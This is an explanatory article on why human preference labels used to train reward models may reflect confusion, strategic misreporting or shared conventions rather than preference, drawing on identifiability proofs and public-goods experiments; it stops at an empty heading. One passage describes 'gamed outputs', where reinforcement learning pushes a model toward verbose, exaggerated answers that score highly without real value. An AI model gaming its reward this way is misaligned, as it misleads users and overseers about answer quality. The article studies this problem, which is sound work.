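# Telling learned preferences from rater confusion and coordination failure in reward models

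## How human choices become a reward model, and what else a choice can record

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to an answer written by an AI system. To train it, developers collect many thousands of choices in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. The program learns from these choices which answers people tend to favour, and developers then use its scores to train the AI system. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It was central to landmark models such as InstructGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026).

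The person who chooses is a rater (companies also say annotator or labeler), and the recorded choice is a preference label. The label records which answer the rater picked but not why, so it may not reflect a preference. The rater may have liked the answer better, misread the question, hoped to push the model in some direction, or guessed what other raters would pick. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and telling them apart depends largely on how the developer sets up the choices and pays for them.

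### From a choice to a score

A language model starts out as a predictor of the next word in a text. Developers first fine-tune it on good answers written by people, so that it responds to requests. This method is limited because nobody can write down the one correct answer where tone, tact or creativity matter. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers next collect comparisons. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which is correct but also longer and more cautious.

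To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in a part that outputs a single number, r. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives the right-hand form, which is the logistic function of the score difference. Only that difference matters, so scores of 3.85 and 3 lead to the same prediction as scores of 0.85 and 0. For a difference of 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and 1/1.43 is about 0.70, so the reward model predicts that raters will choose A about 70% of the time.

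Training needs a measure of error, the loss, and here it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model had given to the choice the rater actually made:

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))) )

At a gap of 0.85, a rater who chooses A produces a loss of 0.36, and a rater who chooses B produces a loss of 1.21. Each label pushes the gap toward the rater's choice by an amount equal to the probability of the other choice, so a label for A pushes it up by 0.30 units and a label for B pushes it down by 0.70. If 70 raters chose A and 30 chose B, the upward and downward pushes each total 21, and the gap stays at 0.85 whether the 30 raters preferred B or clicked the wrong button.

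Lambert, in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, calls the formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature. It is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained its reward model on human pairs with exactly this objective, starting from a language model of 72 billion parameters, and found that a single pass through the data worked best. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the score represents whatever aspects of the answers the annotator was using. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists some of what this single number combines, including helpfulness, honesty, taste, length, the rater's culture and the layout of the rating screen. Some information is lost before training. Raters often mark a graded scale (early work on Claude used eight points, with no tie allowed), but nearly everyone then reduces the mark to chosen and rejected, so a slight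 preference for A leaves the same record as a certain one.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise the average score of its answers minus a penalty. The penalty is τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the fine-tuned model it started as. Without the penalty, the model can drift toward answers that score well because of mistakes in the reward model.

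### Where human choices still enter

Verifiable rewards are an alternative to human labels. In mathematics or programming, a program can check whether the result matches or the tests pass, and developers can train directly against that check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that used only verifiable rewards in its reinforcement learning. Every prompt had a programmatic check, so the team never had to train a reward model, whose noise could have dominated the training signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, concentrates on reasoning and agents and assumes the model already follows instructions. Flattery doesn't affect a programmatic check, but the check may test for the wrong thing.

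Preferences are for the remaining cases, where no right answer exists, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. *StoryAlign* (2026) makes this point about fiction and cites a collection of 43,827 human-labelled pairs from Reddit for judging creative writing. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement, since a checker usually captures a narrow part of quality and leaves out helpfulness, safety and style.

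*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a model in eight stages, with checkable mathematics and code early and RLHF last. The team chose this order because a preference score on an open-ended task is the easiest reward to exploit, and a late stage leaves less time to exploit it. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. The team commissioned no new human annotation, so any human judgement that reached the model came through data and components that others had released, under rating conditions the team did not set.

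Anthropic still pays for new human judgements. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not separate human labels from machine-made ones. Companies normally keep their detailed instructions to raters private, as Lambert notes, so outsiders can rarely examine how those instructions shape the labels.

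### Four sources of a label

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A says in three lines to blot the stain, use cold water, and add a drop of washing-up liquid. Answer B is a page long and gives the same advice, but also explains why wine stains wool and ends by recommending a dry cleaner. Four raters pick B.

One rater picks B because she likes to know why a remedy works. She would pick it again next week, even if the answers were in the other order or the question were worded differently. She has a *genuine preference*, meaning a judgement she holds on the matter asked about, which stays the same under equivalent ways of asking.

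A rater may think A is better but choose B because they mixed up the two buttons. *Confusion* covers any label that differs from the rater's preference because the rater misread the answers, the question or the payment rule.

Another rater owns a dry-cleaning shop. He can see that A is the better answer but picks B because he hopes future models will send people to dry cleaners. This is *strategic misreporting*, which means knowingly giving a label that differs from one's preference to gain pay or influence over the model.

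The remaining rater has heard that the longer answer usually wins. She expects the others to choose by length, so she does the same without weighing the advice. A rule like this, that raters can converge on without judging quality, is a *shared convention*.

The last two can overlap, since a rater who privately likes A but follows the length rule for a bonus has also misreported for gain. They differ in what would change the label. If the raters learn that everyone else has stopped counting lines, the one who followed the convention no longer has a reason to pick B, while the shop owner keeps labeling as before.

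Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use sixty years of survey research to classify answers differently. They distinguish genuine preferences from preferences that people construct on the spot, measurement artifacts, and non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no opinion but give one when asked. On their account, a genuine preference tends to hold steady over time and across equivalent wordings, to predict what the person does, and to fit with the person's related attitudes. Their scheme has no separate category for misreporting or conventions, and they do not claim that it is exhaustive. But it covers a case that the jumper example misses, in which a rater has no view and still has to click something. A random click adds noise much as confusion does, but if the rater falls back on length, the result is a convention.

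Constructed preferences are harder to classify. Ghafouri and colleagues allow that a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, if the variation comes from weighing real considerations rather than from surface wording or answer order. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

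A *gamed output* is an answer that earns a high score through features that sway raters or the reward model without being what raters want. Suppose a reward model has learned from the length convention that one extra page is worth 0.85 points. If it credits length in proportion, three extra pages are worth 2.55 points, and it predicts a 93% win for a kind of answer no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning steers the language model toward such answers. Liu and colleagues describe the result as high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility, and give repetitive, verbose and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical cases. They add that good accuracy on held-out pairs does not rule this out, because optimisation moves the language model toward answers that were rare or absent in those pairs. A gamed output therefore does not prove that the raters went wrong, since the reward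 model may have extrapolated incorrectly from sincere labels.

### Two ways to pay two raters

Conventions and misreporting depend on incentives, and game theory can describe precisely how. Two raters look at the jumper answers, and each picks A or B without seeing the other's choice. A *payoff* is what a rater gets from a combination of choices, here in dollars. Each cell below lists the first rater's payoff, then the second's.

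Suppose first that the developer has set an answer key in advance, both raters know the key lists A, and each earns a dollar for matching it.

| Pay for matching the key (A) | Second rater picks A | Second rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater picks A | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| First rater picks B | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A *best reply* is the choice that gives a rater the highest payoff, given what the other rater does. Here the best reply is A whether the other rater picks A or B. A *dominant strategy* is a way of answering that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other raters do, so a rater who has one can ignore what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a pattern of answering in which no rater would gain by changing only their own answer. The only equilibrium in this table is for both raters to pick A.

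Now the developer drops the key and pays each rater a dollar for matching the other.

| Pay for matching each other | Second rater picks A | Second rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater picks A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First rater picks B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best reply to A is still A, but the best reply to B is now B, so neither rater has a dominant strategy. The game has three equilibria: both raters pick A, both pick B, or both toss a coin. If both toss a coin, each earns 50 cents on average and cannot earn more by changing strategy alone.

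This table doesn't include the raters' opinions of the answers. Suppose a rater prefers A but believes there is a 60% chance that the other rater will pick B, the longer answer. Picking A earns her 40 cents on average, and picking B earns her 60. If the other rater reasons the same way, both pick B, though both think A is better. This is a *coordination failure*, in which raters who know their own preferences settle on a less informative equilibrium, or on none, because each answers according to what she expects others to say. Economists often use the term for outcomes that leave the players worse off, but these two raters earn the same dollar they would have earned by both picking A. The developer is worse off, because the reward model learns to score B above A.

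Real raters care about more than money. If the same rater values giving her honest opinion at more than 20 cents, she picks A after all. The answer key also solves the problem less neatly than the first table suggests. Picking A is dominant there even for a rater who sincerely likes B's explanation, and she loses a dollar if she says so. Paying raters to match the key rewards honesty only where the developer already knows the right label, and no such key exists for most questions of taste. That is one attraction of paying raters to agree with each other, which real schemes do in more elaborate ways than this table shows.

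A comparison can be between two answers shown to a rater, or between reward models trained on labels gathered under different conditions. For example, a developer might pay one group of raters a flat fee per label and give another group, labeling the same pairs, a bonus for matching other raters' choices. If answer B outscores answer A only in the reward model trained on the second group's labels, and the groups were otherwise alike, the bonus is a more likely cause of B's lead than the raters' taste.

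## Why the labels alone cannot show their cause

Analysing ordinary labels, however cleverly, can only partly reveal their causes, because quite different mixtures of preference, confusion and convention can produce the same labels. Choosing between these mixtures takes information from elsewhere. A developer could get some of it by paying two groups of raters differently, though this costs more than collecting one set of labels.

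Suppose a large number of raters judge one pair of answers. A share c of them are confused and pick at random. A share k follow a shared convention, such as choosing the longer answer. Everyone else answers from preference and picks A with probability s. The chance that a label favours A is then

P(A chosen) = (1 − c − k) × s + c × 1/2 + k × g

where g is 1 if the convention favours A and 0 if it favours B. The probability s is an average over people. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on AI judges that predict how human opinion divides, defines its pooled rate in the same way, as the mean of each rater's own chance of choosing an answer. An s of 0.70 could therefore mean that every rater wavers, or that 70% of them always pick A and the rest never do.

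The developer observes only the left-hand side, one number, while the right-hand side has at least three unknowns. The formula also has no term for strategic misreporting, so the dry cleaner in the jumper example would count toward s as if he were sincere.

### Four populations with the same 70%

Here are four groups of raters, judging a pair in which A is the longer answer.

| Population | Share choosing A | Bradley-Terry gap | Same choice when asked twice | Share choosing A after B becomes the longer answer |
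|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: every rater picks A with chance 0.70 | 70% | 0.85 | 58% | 70% |
| Divided: 70% firmly prefer A, 30% firmly prefer B | 70% | 0.85 | 100% | 70% |
| Part-guessing: 40% firmly prefer A, 60% guess | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| Convention-led: 40% follow a convention favouring A, 60% guess | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 30% |

In the part-guessing population, the formula gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.70. The calculation for the convention-led population is the same, except that k × g replaces the preference term. All four populations produce a 70/30 split of labels, so the Bradley-Terry gap is log(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 for each. With a million more labels, we could estimate the 70% more precisely, but we still could not tell what caused it.

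Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved a general version of this. They assumed anonymous labels, a forced choice between two answers, and raters who toss a fair coin when they have no preference. Such labels determine A's lead over B, which is 40 percentage points here, and almost nothing else. With that lead, the share of responses that express no preference could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. If two populations produce the same labels, any test that uses only those labels will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. If guesses leaned one way by an unknown amount, the cause would be even harder to identify.

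If each rater judges the same pair again, a wavering rater repeats her choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while divided raters always repeat theirs. In the part-guessing population, the 40% with a firm view repeat it and half of the 60% who guess match their first guess by chance, so the repeat rate is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70. The convention-led population also has a rate of 0.70, because people who follow a rule are as consistent as people who hold an opinion. These figures assume that raters judge the pair afresh. If they remember their first answer, self-agreement will look too high.

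Saravanan and colleagues use the repeats to measure lasting differences between raters. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time in every population in the table. Divided raters never disagree with themselves, so stable differences between people account for all 42 points. Wavering raters disagree with themselves 42% of the time, so stable differences account for none of it. In each of the other two populations, stable differences account for 12 points. Saravanan and colleagues warn that a stable difference may reflect values or a different reading of the task.

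Letting raters abstain reveals how many have no preference. But even if everyone who was guessing abstained, the part-guessing and convention-led populations would still look identical, with 60% abstaining and 40% choosing A. A rater who has misread the question will probably not abstain, because she doesn't know she is confused.

A rater who answers the same comparison differently on different occasions may also have either a weak preference or trouble with the task. Suppose every rater firmly prefers A but 60% of the time forgets which button is which and picks at random. Each would choose A 70% of the time and repeat the previous choice 58% of the time, exactly as a fully attentive rater with a mild preference for A could.

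The developer can distinguish the convention-led population only by changing the feature behind the convention. If an editor shortens A and lengthens B without changing the advice in either, the raters who follow length switch to B, and A's share falls to 0.6 × 1/2 = 30%. The part-guessing population stays at 70%, provided its firm raters liked A for something other than its length. If those raters like long answers, they switch too. The developer can therefore learn from the edit that the labels depend on length, but not whether the raters are following a taste or a convention.

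### Any preference fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an observer who has seen all of a person's behaviour cannot infer the person's preferences from it alone. They describe a person using a reward function R, which gives what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, with all the person's errors and biases included. Together these produce a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every possible situation. An explanation (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

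They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner ignores R and always outputs π, so it fits the behaviour whatever R is.

A rater who always picks the longer answer may prefer length and report that accurately, may dislike length and press the wrong button every time, or may have no view and pick by habit. All three explanations predict the same label on every pair, including the repeated and edited ones.

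Two of those accounts sound far-fetched, but the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation that fits does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Applying p to R gives π and takes very little code, so no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. The two far-fetched explanations are hardly more complex than π, because each adds only a few lines to a program for the behaviour. One defines a planner that ignores wants. The other defines a person who wants to do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other.

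Reversing a good explanation also adds little complexity. If we replace R with −R, and p with a planner that treats every reward as its opposite, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. So the claim that a rater likes long answers and the claim that she dislikes them are about equally simple. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not let us infer which claim is true.

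Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would call reasonable is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify each bias and its strength, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This is open to doubt. If people really do have goals and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest description of their behaviour may well include those goals. Even then, the reversed explanation would be about as short, so favouring simpler explanations would not reveal whether a rater likes or dislikes something.

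An assumption about the wants or the planner does help. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since observation alone cannot supply them. They give the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and trust her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is better. The call fits both explanations, even though they give her exactly opposite aims. An observer could tell them apart by watching her play when she knows Bob's hand, but only by already assuming that she pursues her aim sensibly.

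Stronger assumptions about how an agent chooses let an observer infer more about its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares two such assumptions. If the observer assumes only that the agent learns well enough to do, in the long run, about as well as the best choice would have done, the observer can infer the agent's favourite action in each situation but, in general, nothing about how it ranks the others. If the observer instead assumes that the agent chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which has the same exponential form as Bradley-Terry, the observer can bound the error in the whole estimated reward function. The Bradley-Terry model thus includes a normative assumption, that raters choose better answers more often.

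*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes the theorem to mean that any method must either assume how wants lead to behaviour or learn it from data. Learning it requires some cases in which the wants are known. Economists face the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of work in economics and machine learning, notes that a known reward makes it easier to infer a person's beliefs. One example is a player serving in a game, whose reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A developer can create a similar case by paying raters to give an answer that the developer already knows is right. If the pay is what the raters want, their remaining mistakes are evidence of how their wants lead to behaviour. The developer still has to assume that raters make similar mistakes on ordinary pairs, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

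### What pooling does to raters who differ

Pooled labels can mislead even if every rater is attentive and sincere. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions she followed. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such labels ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often, on average, voters prefer it to each of the others.

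An example from their proofs can be restated with 100 raters ranking three answers. Sixty raters rank them A, B, C, thirty rank them B, C, A, and ten rank them C, B, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% |

B gets the highest score, although 60 of the 100 raters rank A first. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also count half a win for each answer against itself, which changes the averages but not their order.) With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the fitted score of B is about 0.15 above that of A. The reward model therefore predicts that 54% of raters will choose B over A, but 60% chose A.

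At the best fit, an answer's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. B gets most of its wins from C, and a win over C counts as much as a win over A. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a model that can give each answer any score, so real training will follow it only approximately.

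A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one response to the other. Suppose half the raters value B at 3 points more than A, and the other half value it at 1 point less. B is then better by 1 point on average. If instead half value B at 1 point more and half at 3 points less, B is worse by 1 point on average. The labels split evenly in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues use this pair of cases to prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone.

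Pooling does less harm when the hidden influences are random noise. If they shift each answer's value by independent random amounts drawn from the same well-behaved distribution, the scores rank the answers by their average values. Some kinds of random misjudgement may behave like this, but a length convention does not, because it favours one kind of answer every time.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose eleven of the sixty raters in the example who rank A first claim to prefer C to B. B's win rate against C then drops to 79% and its average win rate to 59.5%, so A takes first place. The pooled labels don't distinguish these eleven from raters who really prefer C to B.

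### Would a richer noise model be enough?

A statistician might reply that all this is unfair to statistics. The developer can record who gave each label and estimate how reliable each rater is. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two extensions of Bradley-Terry that do this. One gives each rater a probability of reporting the label that fits the shared scores instead of its opposite. The other gives each rater a coefficient α:

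P(this rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with a large α follows the shared scores closely, and one with an α near zero is guessing. A negative α means the rater tends to answer backwards. Such models can identify the guessers and correct for raters who systematically reverse their labels, given enough pairs per rater.

This correction works well in the part-guessing population. The 40% with firm views agree with each other across many pairs and the guessers agree with nobody, so the model relies on the people with views. In the convention-led population, the 40% who agree with each other are choosing by length, and the same calculation rates them as the most reliable. The correction therefore makes the scores a cleaner measure of length. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), an emotion benchmark that fits a reliability coefficient to each annotator, cautions that the coefficient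 is a model estimate and not an independent measure of accuracy.

There is also a reversal problem, similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's. Changing the sign of every α and every score leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot show whether most raters are right or most are backwards. Developers normally assume that most are right.

Estimating reliability separately for each label creates another difficulty. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a label a weight w, the probability that it transmits the true preference and not its opposite. The chance of seeing that label is then

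1/2 + (w − 1/2) × m

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the true preference agrees with the label. For a 70% chance of a label for A, the product must equal 0.20. A mild preference for A with perfect reporting fits (m = 0.4, w = 1). So does a certain preference for A that comes through 70% of the time (m = 1, w = 0.7), and so does a certain preference for B that usually comes out backwards (m = −1, w = 0.3).

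Another approach looks for groups of raters with different tastes. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, pairwise choices from mixed raters do not identify the underlying distribution of preferences. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits several Bradley-Terry rankings at once and tests the method on simulated data with known parameters. The method recovered the parameters in most settings but failed when noise dominated, or when there were many groups with highly correlated scores. Raters who value explanation and raters who favor length would often have correlated scores, because thorough answers tend to be long. Even if the method recovered each group and its ranking perfectly, someone would still have to find out why the group ranks answers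 that way.

Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a spread of values for each answer instead of a single score. They took a dataset in which some labels were based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite standard so that the request no longer revealed which standard applied. In one version of their method, the answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when the two were mixed. The lower figure indicated that the labels depended on something missing from the data. The researchers knew what was missing because they had mixed the standards. With ordinary labels, a wide spread could come from different values, different readings of the instructions, or inattention.

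Strategic raters are even harder for a noise model to handle, because their labels need not be noisy. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model such a rater as answering exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, but from a false set of preferences. A separate model fitted to that rater recovers the false preferences, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. Honest raters can cause the same problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from the one the developer intended.

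### What a design has to vary

The developer therefore has to collect data in which different causes would produce different labels. The cheapest way is to show raters the same item more than once, which matters in practice because real raters are often inconsistent. Repeats distinguish raters who disagree with each other from raters who change their own answers. They cannot identify raters who follow a convention or lie consistently, because those raters give the same answer every time.

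Changing features affects g. If an edit moves the convention from A to B and leaves c, k and s unchanged, the share choosing A falls by exactly k. The edit must not change what raters sincerely value, which is hard to guarantee for a feature like length.

Changing the payoffs helps with that problem, because ending a bonus for matching removes a reason to follow the convention but doesn't remove a sincere preference for long answers. But a change in pay can also alter how carefully raters read, in which case c changes along with k. Raters may also keep following the convention out of habit after the bonus ends.

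In test items with known answers, the right label is fixed. If the convention points toward the right answer in some of these items and away from it in others, the error rates for the two groups give two equations, which are enough to solve for c and k. The estimates apply to ordinary pairs only if raters treat them the same way as test items, and raters who can spot the test items have a reason to treat them differently.

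## How laboratory economics separates confusion from motive

Experimental economists have long argued about how to interpret a choice that is ambiguous in the same way as a preference label. In a simple game played for real money, people give some of their money away when they would earn more by keeping it. They may want the other players to do well, or they may have misunderstood the game, and the gift looks the same either way. To find out which, economists changed the payoffs or the partners and tested whether people still gave.

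### A gift that may be a mistake

*Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Houser and Kurzban, 2002) uses a linear public goods game in which each of four players gets 50 tokens per round. A player earns one cent for each token she keeps. If she gives a token to the group, every member, including her, earns half a cent. Giving a token therefore earns the group two cents in total but leaves the giver half a cent worse off than if she had kept it.

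If a player gives g tokens and the other three together give G, she earns, in cents,

earnings = (50 − g) + ½ × (g + G) = 50 − ½g + ½G

| Her gift | Others give 0 | Others give 75 | Others give 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 50 | 87.5 | 125 |
| 25 tokens | 37.5 | 75 | 112.5 |
| 50 tokens | 25 | 62.5 | 100 |

The top figure in every column is the largest, so giving nothing is a dominant strategy for a player who wants only money. The four players earn 50 cents each if they all keep everything and a dollar each if they all give everything.

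Real players fall somewhere in between. According to Andreoni's *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (1995), they typically give about half their tokens at first and 15–25% by the tenth round. Andreoni considers two explanations. One is kindness, meaning any taste for cooperating, such as concern for the others or pleasure in giving. The other is confusion about which choice earns the most. Giving nothing earns the most, so a confused player can err only by giving too much. Someone who picks a number from 0 to 50 at random gives 25 tokens on average and looks moderately generous.

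### Paying by rank

Andreoni removed the reasons for kindness and measured how much giving was left. He used groups of five, with 60 tokens per player and the same half-cent return, and reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Forty students played the ordinary game. Another forty were paid by rank. The highest earner in each group received 95 cents, and the others received 87, 80, 73 and 65.

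These five payments always add up to $4, so the group cannot earn more by cooperating. Giving a token costs the giver half a cent and earns everyone else half a cent, so the giver loses one cent relative to each of them. Giving nothing is still the dominant strategy, but a player can now improve in rank only at another player's expense.

The students paid by rank also learned their rank after each round, which the ordinary players did not. Andreoni therefore had a third group of forty play for ordinary earnings but learn their rank. In round five, 75% of the ordinary players gave something, compared with 65% of those who only learned their rank and 20% of those paid by rank. He attributes the 20% to confusion. The drop from 65% to 20% came from the change in pay alone, so he attributes those 45 points to kindness. The remaining 10 points could reflect either confusion or kindness, because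 some players may have learned how the game works from seeing their rank, while others may have become more competitive.

This is why the design can only put bounds on the shares of kindness and confusion. Averaged over ten rounds, confusion accounted for 33% of the decisions to give and kindness for 43%, which left 23% unclassified. Kindness could therefore account for anything from 43% to 67%. Andreoni's summary, that giving is about half kindness and half confusion, puts kindness roughly in the middle of that range.

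Even these bounds are not firm, because two problems with payment by rank inflate the estimate of confusion. Payment by rank is harder to explain, so it may create confusion that the ordinary game would not. The method also counts any remaining selflessness as confusion. One student playing for rank chose the dominant strategy for half the experiment and then gave everything away, to "give others a chance".

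The bounds are widest in the late rounds, which Houser and Kurzban describe in two ways. In one passage they say that about 38% of the cooperation in rounds six to ten could be due to either cause, and in another that more than half of the contributions cannot be classified. Andreoni's tables can explain both statements, the first by counting players and the second by counting tokens. By his count of players who gave anything, the unclassified shares in those five rounds were 21%, 29%, 48%, 54% and 36%, which average 38%. Over the same rounds, the ordinary players gave 34.4% of their tokens and the players who learned their rank gave 11.2%, a gap equal to about two thirds of the tokens the ordinary players gave.

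Learning their rank made people give much less, but it had a much smaller effect on how many people gave. Andreoni called this a puzzle. It also weakens his summary that givers split about evenly between confusion and kindness, because that summary counts people rather than the amount they gave. If we count tokens given over all ten rounds, about 48% are unclassified, and the shares attributed to confusion and kindness fall to 28% and 23%.

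### Replacing the partners with computers

Houser and Kurzban had 32 students each play ten rounds with three computer players, so that no other person could benefit from what a student gave. The students knew they were playing with computers. Another 20 students played the ordinary game in five groups of four. In each round, the three computers together gave three quarters of the average total that the human groups had given in that round. For example, the human groups averaged 124 tokens in round one, so the computers gave 93.

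The three-quarters figure matches the three computer seats in a group of four, so each student faced about as much giving as a member of a human group would. Before every choice, students saw the computers' total for that round and a reminder that their decision could not affect it.

A gift in this game costs the giver money and benefits no other player. The students still gave 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban take the ratio of these figures, 54%, as the share of ordinary giving due to confusion.

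The ratio depends on two assumptions. One is that people give to computers only because they are confused. Houser and Kurzban name other possible reasons: a student may want to save the experimenter money, may not want to look greedy, or may not believe the instructions. If such reasons account for 5 of the 28.6 points, the share due to confusion falls to 45%.

The other assumption is that people are equally confused in both games. The game with computers may be easier to understand, because a student who knows that the computers will give 93 tokens can work out what each choice pays. Keeping everything earns 96.5 cents and giving everything earns 71.5. If this made confused giving a fifth lower in the computer game, confusion would account for 68% of giving in the human game.

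The samples are also small. Members of a human group respond to each other's giving, so the 20 students provide closer to five independent observations than to 20. Houser and Kurzban add that their human groups gave more than is usual in such games, which makes the share due to confusion look smaller.

### Changing one thing at a time

Houser and Kurzban told students the computers' total in advance so that they wouldn't mistake the changing totals for responses to their own gifts. But the human groups learned the total only after choosing, so the two conditions differed in information as well as in partners. The reported computer sessions also took place later than the human ones.

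A design can come closer to changing only one thing. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a study of people following a crowd, everyone played with bots, but the instructions called them "bots" for one group and "players" for the other. The paper reports that this word was the only practical difference between the conditions, which 988 and 1,009 people completed. A difference in behaviour would therefore reflect what people believed about their partners, not how the partners acted. The drawback is that the researchers hid the bots from half the participants, and raters who discovered something similar might stop believing later instructions.

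The wording of instructions can create or remove confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, cite an experiment in which people gave less to computer partners when the instructions called the gift a donation instead of an investment. In their earlier work with a colleague, measured confusion changed substantially depending on whether the game was about giving to a common fund or taking from it. An experimenter who rewrites the instructions for one group therefore cannot assume that the groups are equally confused. The safest course is to give both groups the same text, examples and quiz, except for the sentence that describes the change.

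### Why giving declines

Economists also disagree about why people give less as the game goes on. In Andreoni's data, the share of giving due to confusion fell from 81% in the first round to 14% in the last. Giving out of kindness first rose and then fell, and he suggests that people who had tried to cooperate gave up when others did not reciprocate.

Houser and Kurzban instead argue that players' growing understanding can explain the whole decline in giving, because confused giving fell by more than total giving. Giving to computers, their measure of confusion, fell from 46% of tokens to 14%, while giving in human groups fell from 62% to 51%. Their method also implies that kindness rose from 16% of tokens in the first round to 37% in the last. That could be true, but we would see the same pattern if confused people learned more slowly in human groups, where they can copy each other's gifts.

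Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) make a similar objection in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, a comment on the earlier paper, and treat the 100% as an upper bound. To find a lower bound, they confused people on purpose. Sixty students chose a number from 0 to 20 in each of 20 rounds and saw only what they earned. They did not know that the number was a gift, or that their earnings depended on other players. They then played the same game with full instructions, and another 36 students played only that version.

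Without instructions, the average choice fell from 53% of the maximum to 36%. With instructions, giving fell from 58% to 17%. The fitted decline was 0.18 points per round without instructions and 0.44 with them, so the first was 41% of the second. Bayer and colleagues call this a lower bound because players without instructions should learn more slowly than ordinary confused players. The 41% is a share of the decline in giving, whereas Houser and Kurzban's 54% is a share of the giving itself, so the two figures do not conflict.

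The same experiment produced evidence of a motive. A statistical test on each student found that, with instructions, 32 of the 60 gave more after the rest of their group had given more. Without instructions, only 4 did. Learning from one's own earnings therefore does not seem to produce conditional cooperation, in which people give more when others do. The published version, *Confusion and learning in the voluntary contributions game* (Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber, 2013), concludes that confusion and learning cannot fully explain either cooperation or its decline. It adds that errors do not necessarily make people look more cooperative than they are. For instance, a kind player who misunderstands the game might give less than she would have wanted to.

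### Does training settle it?

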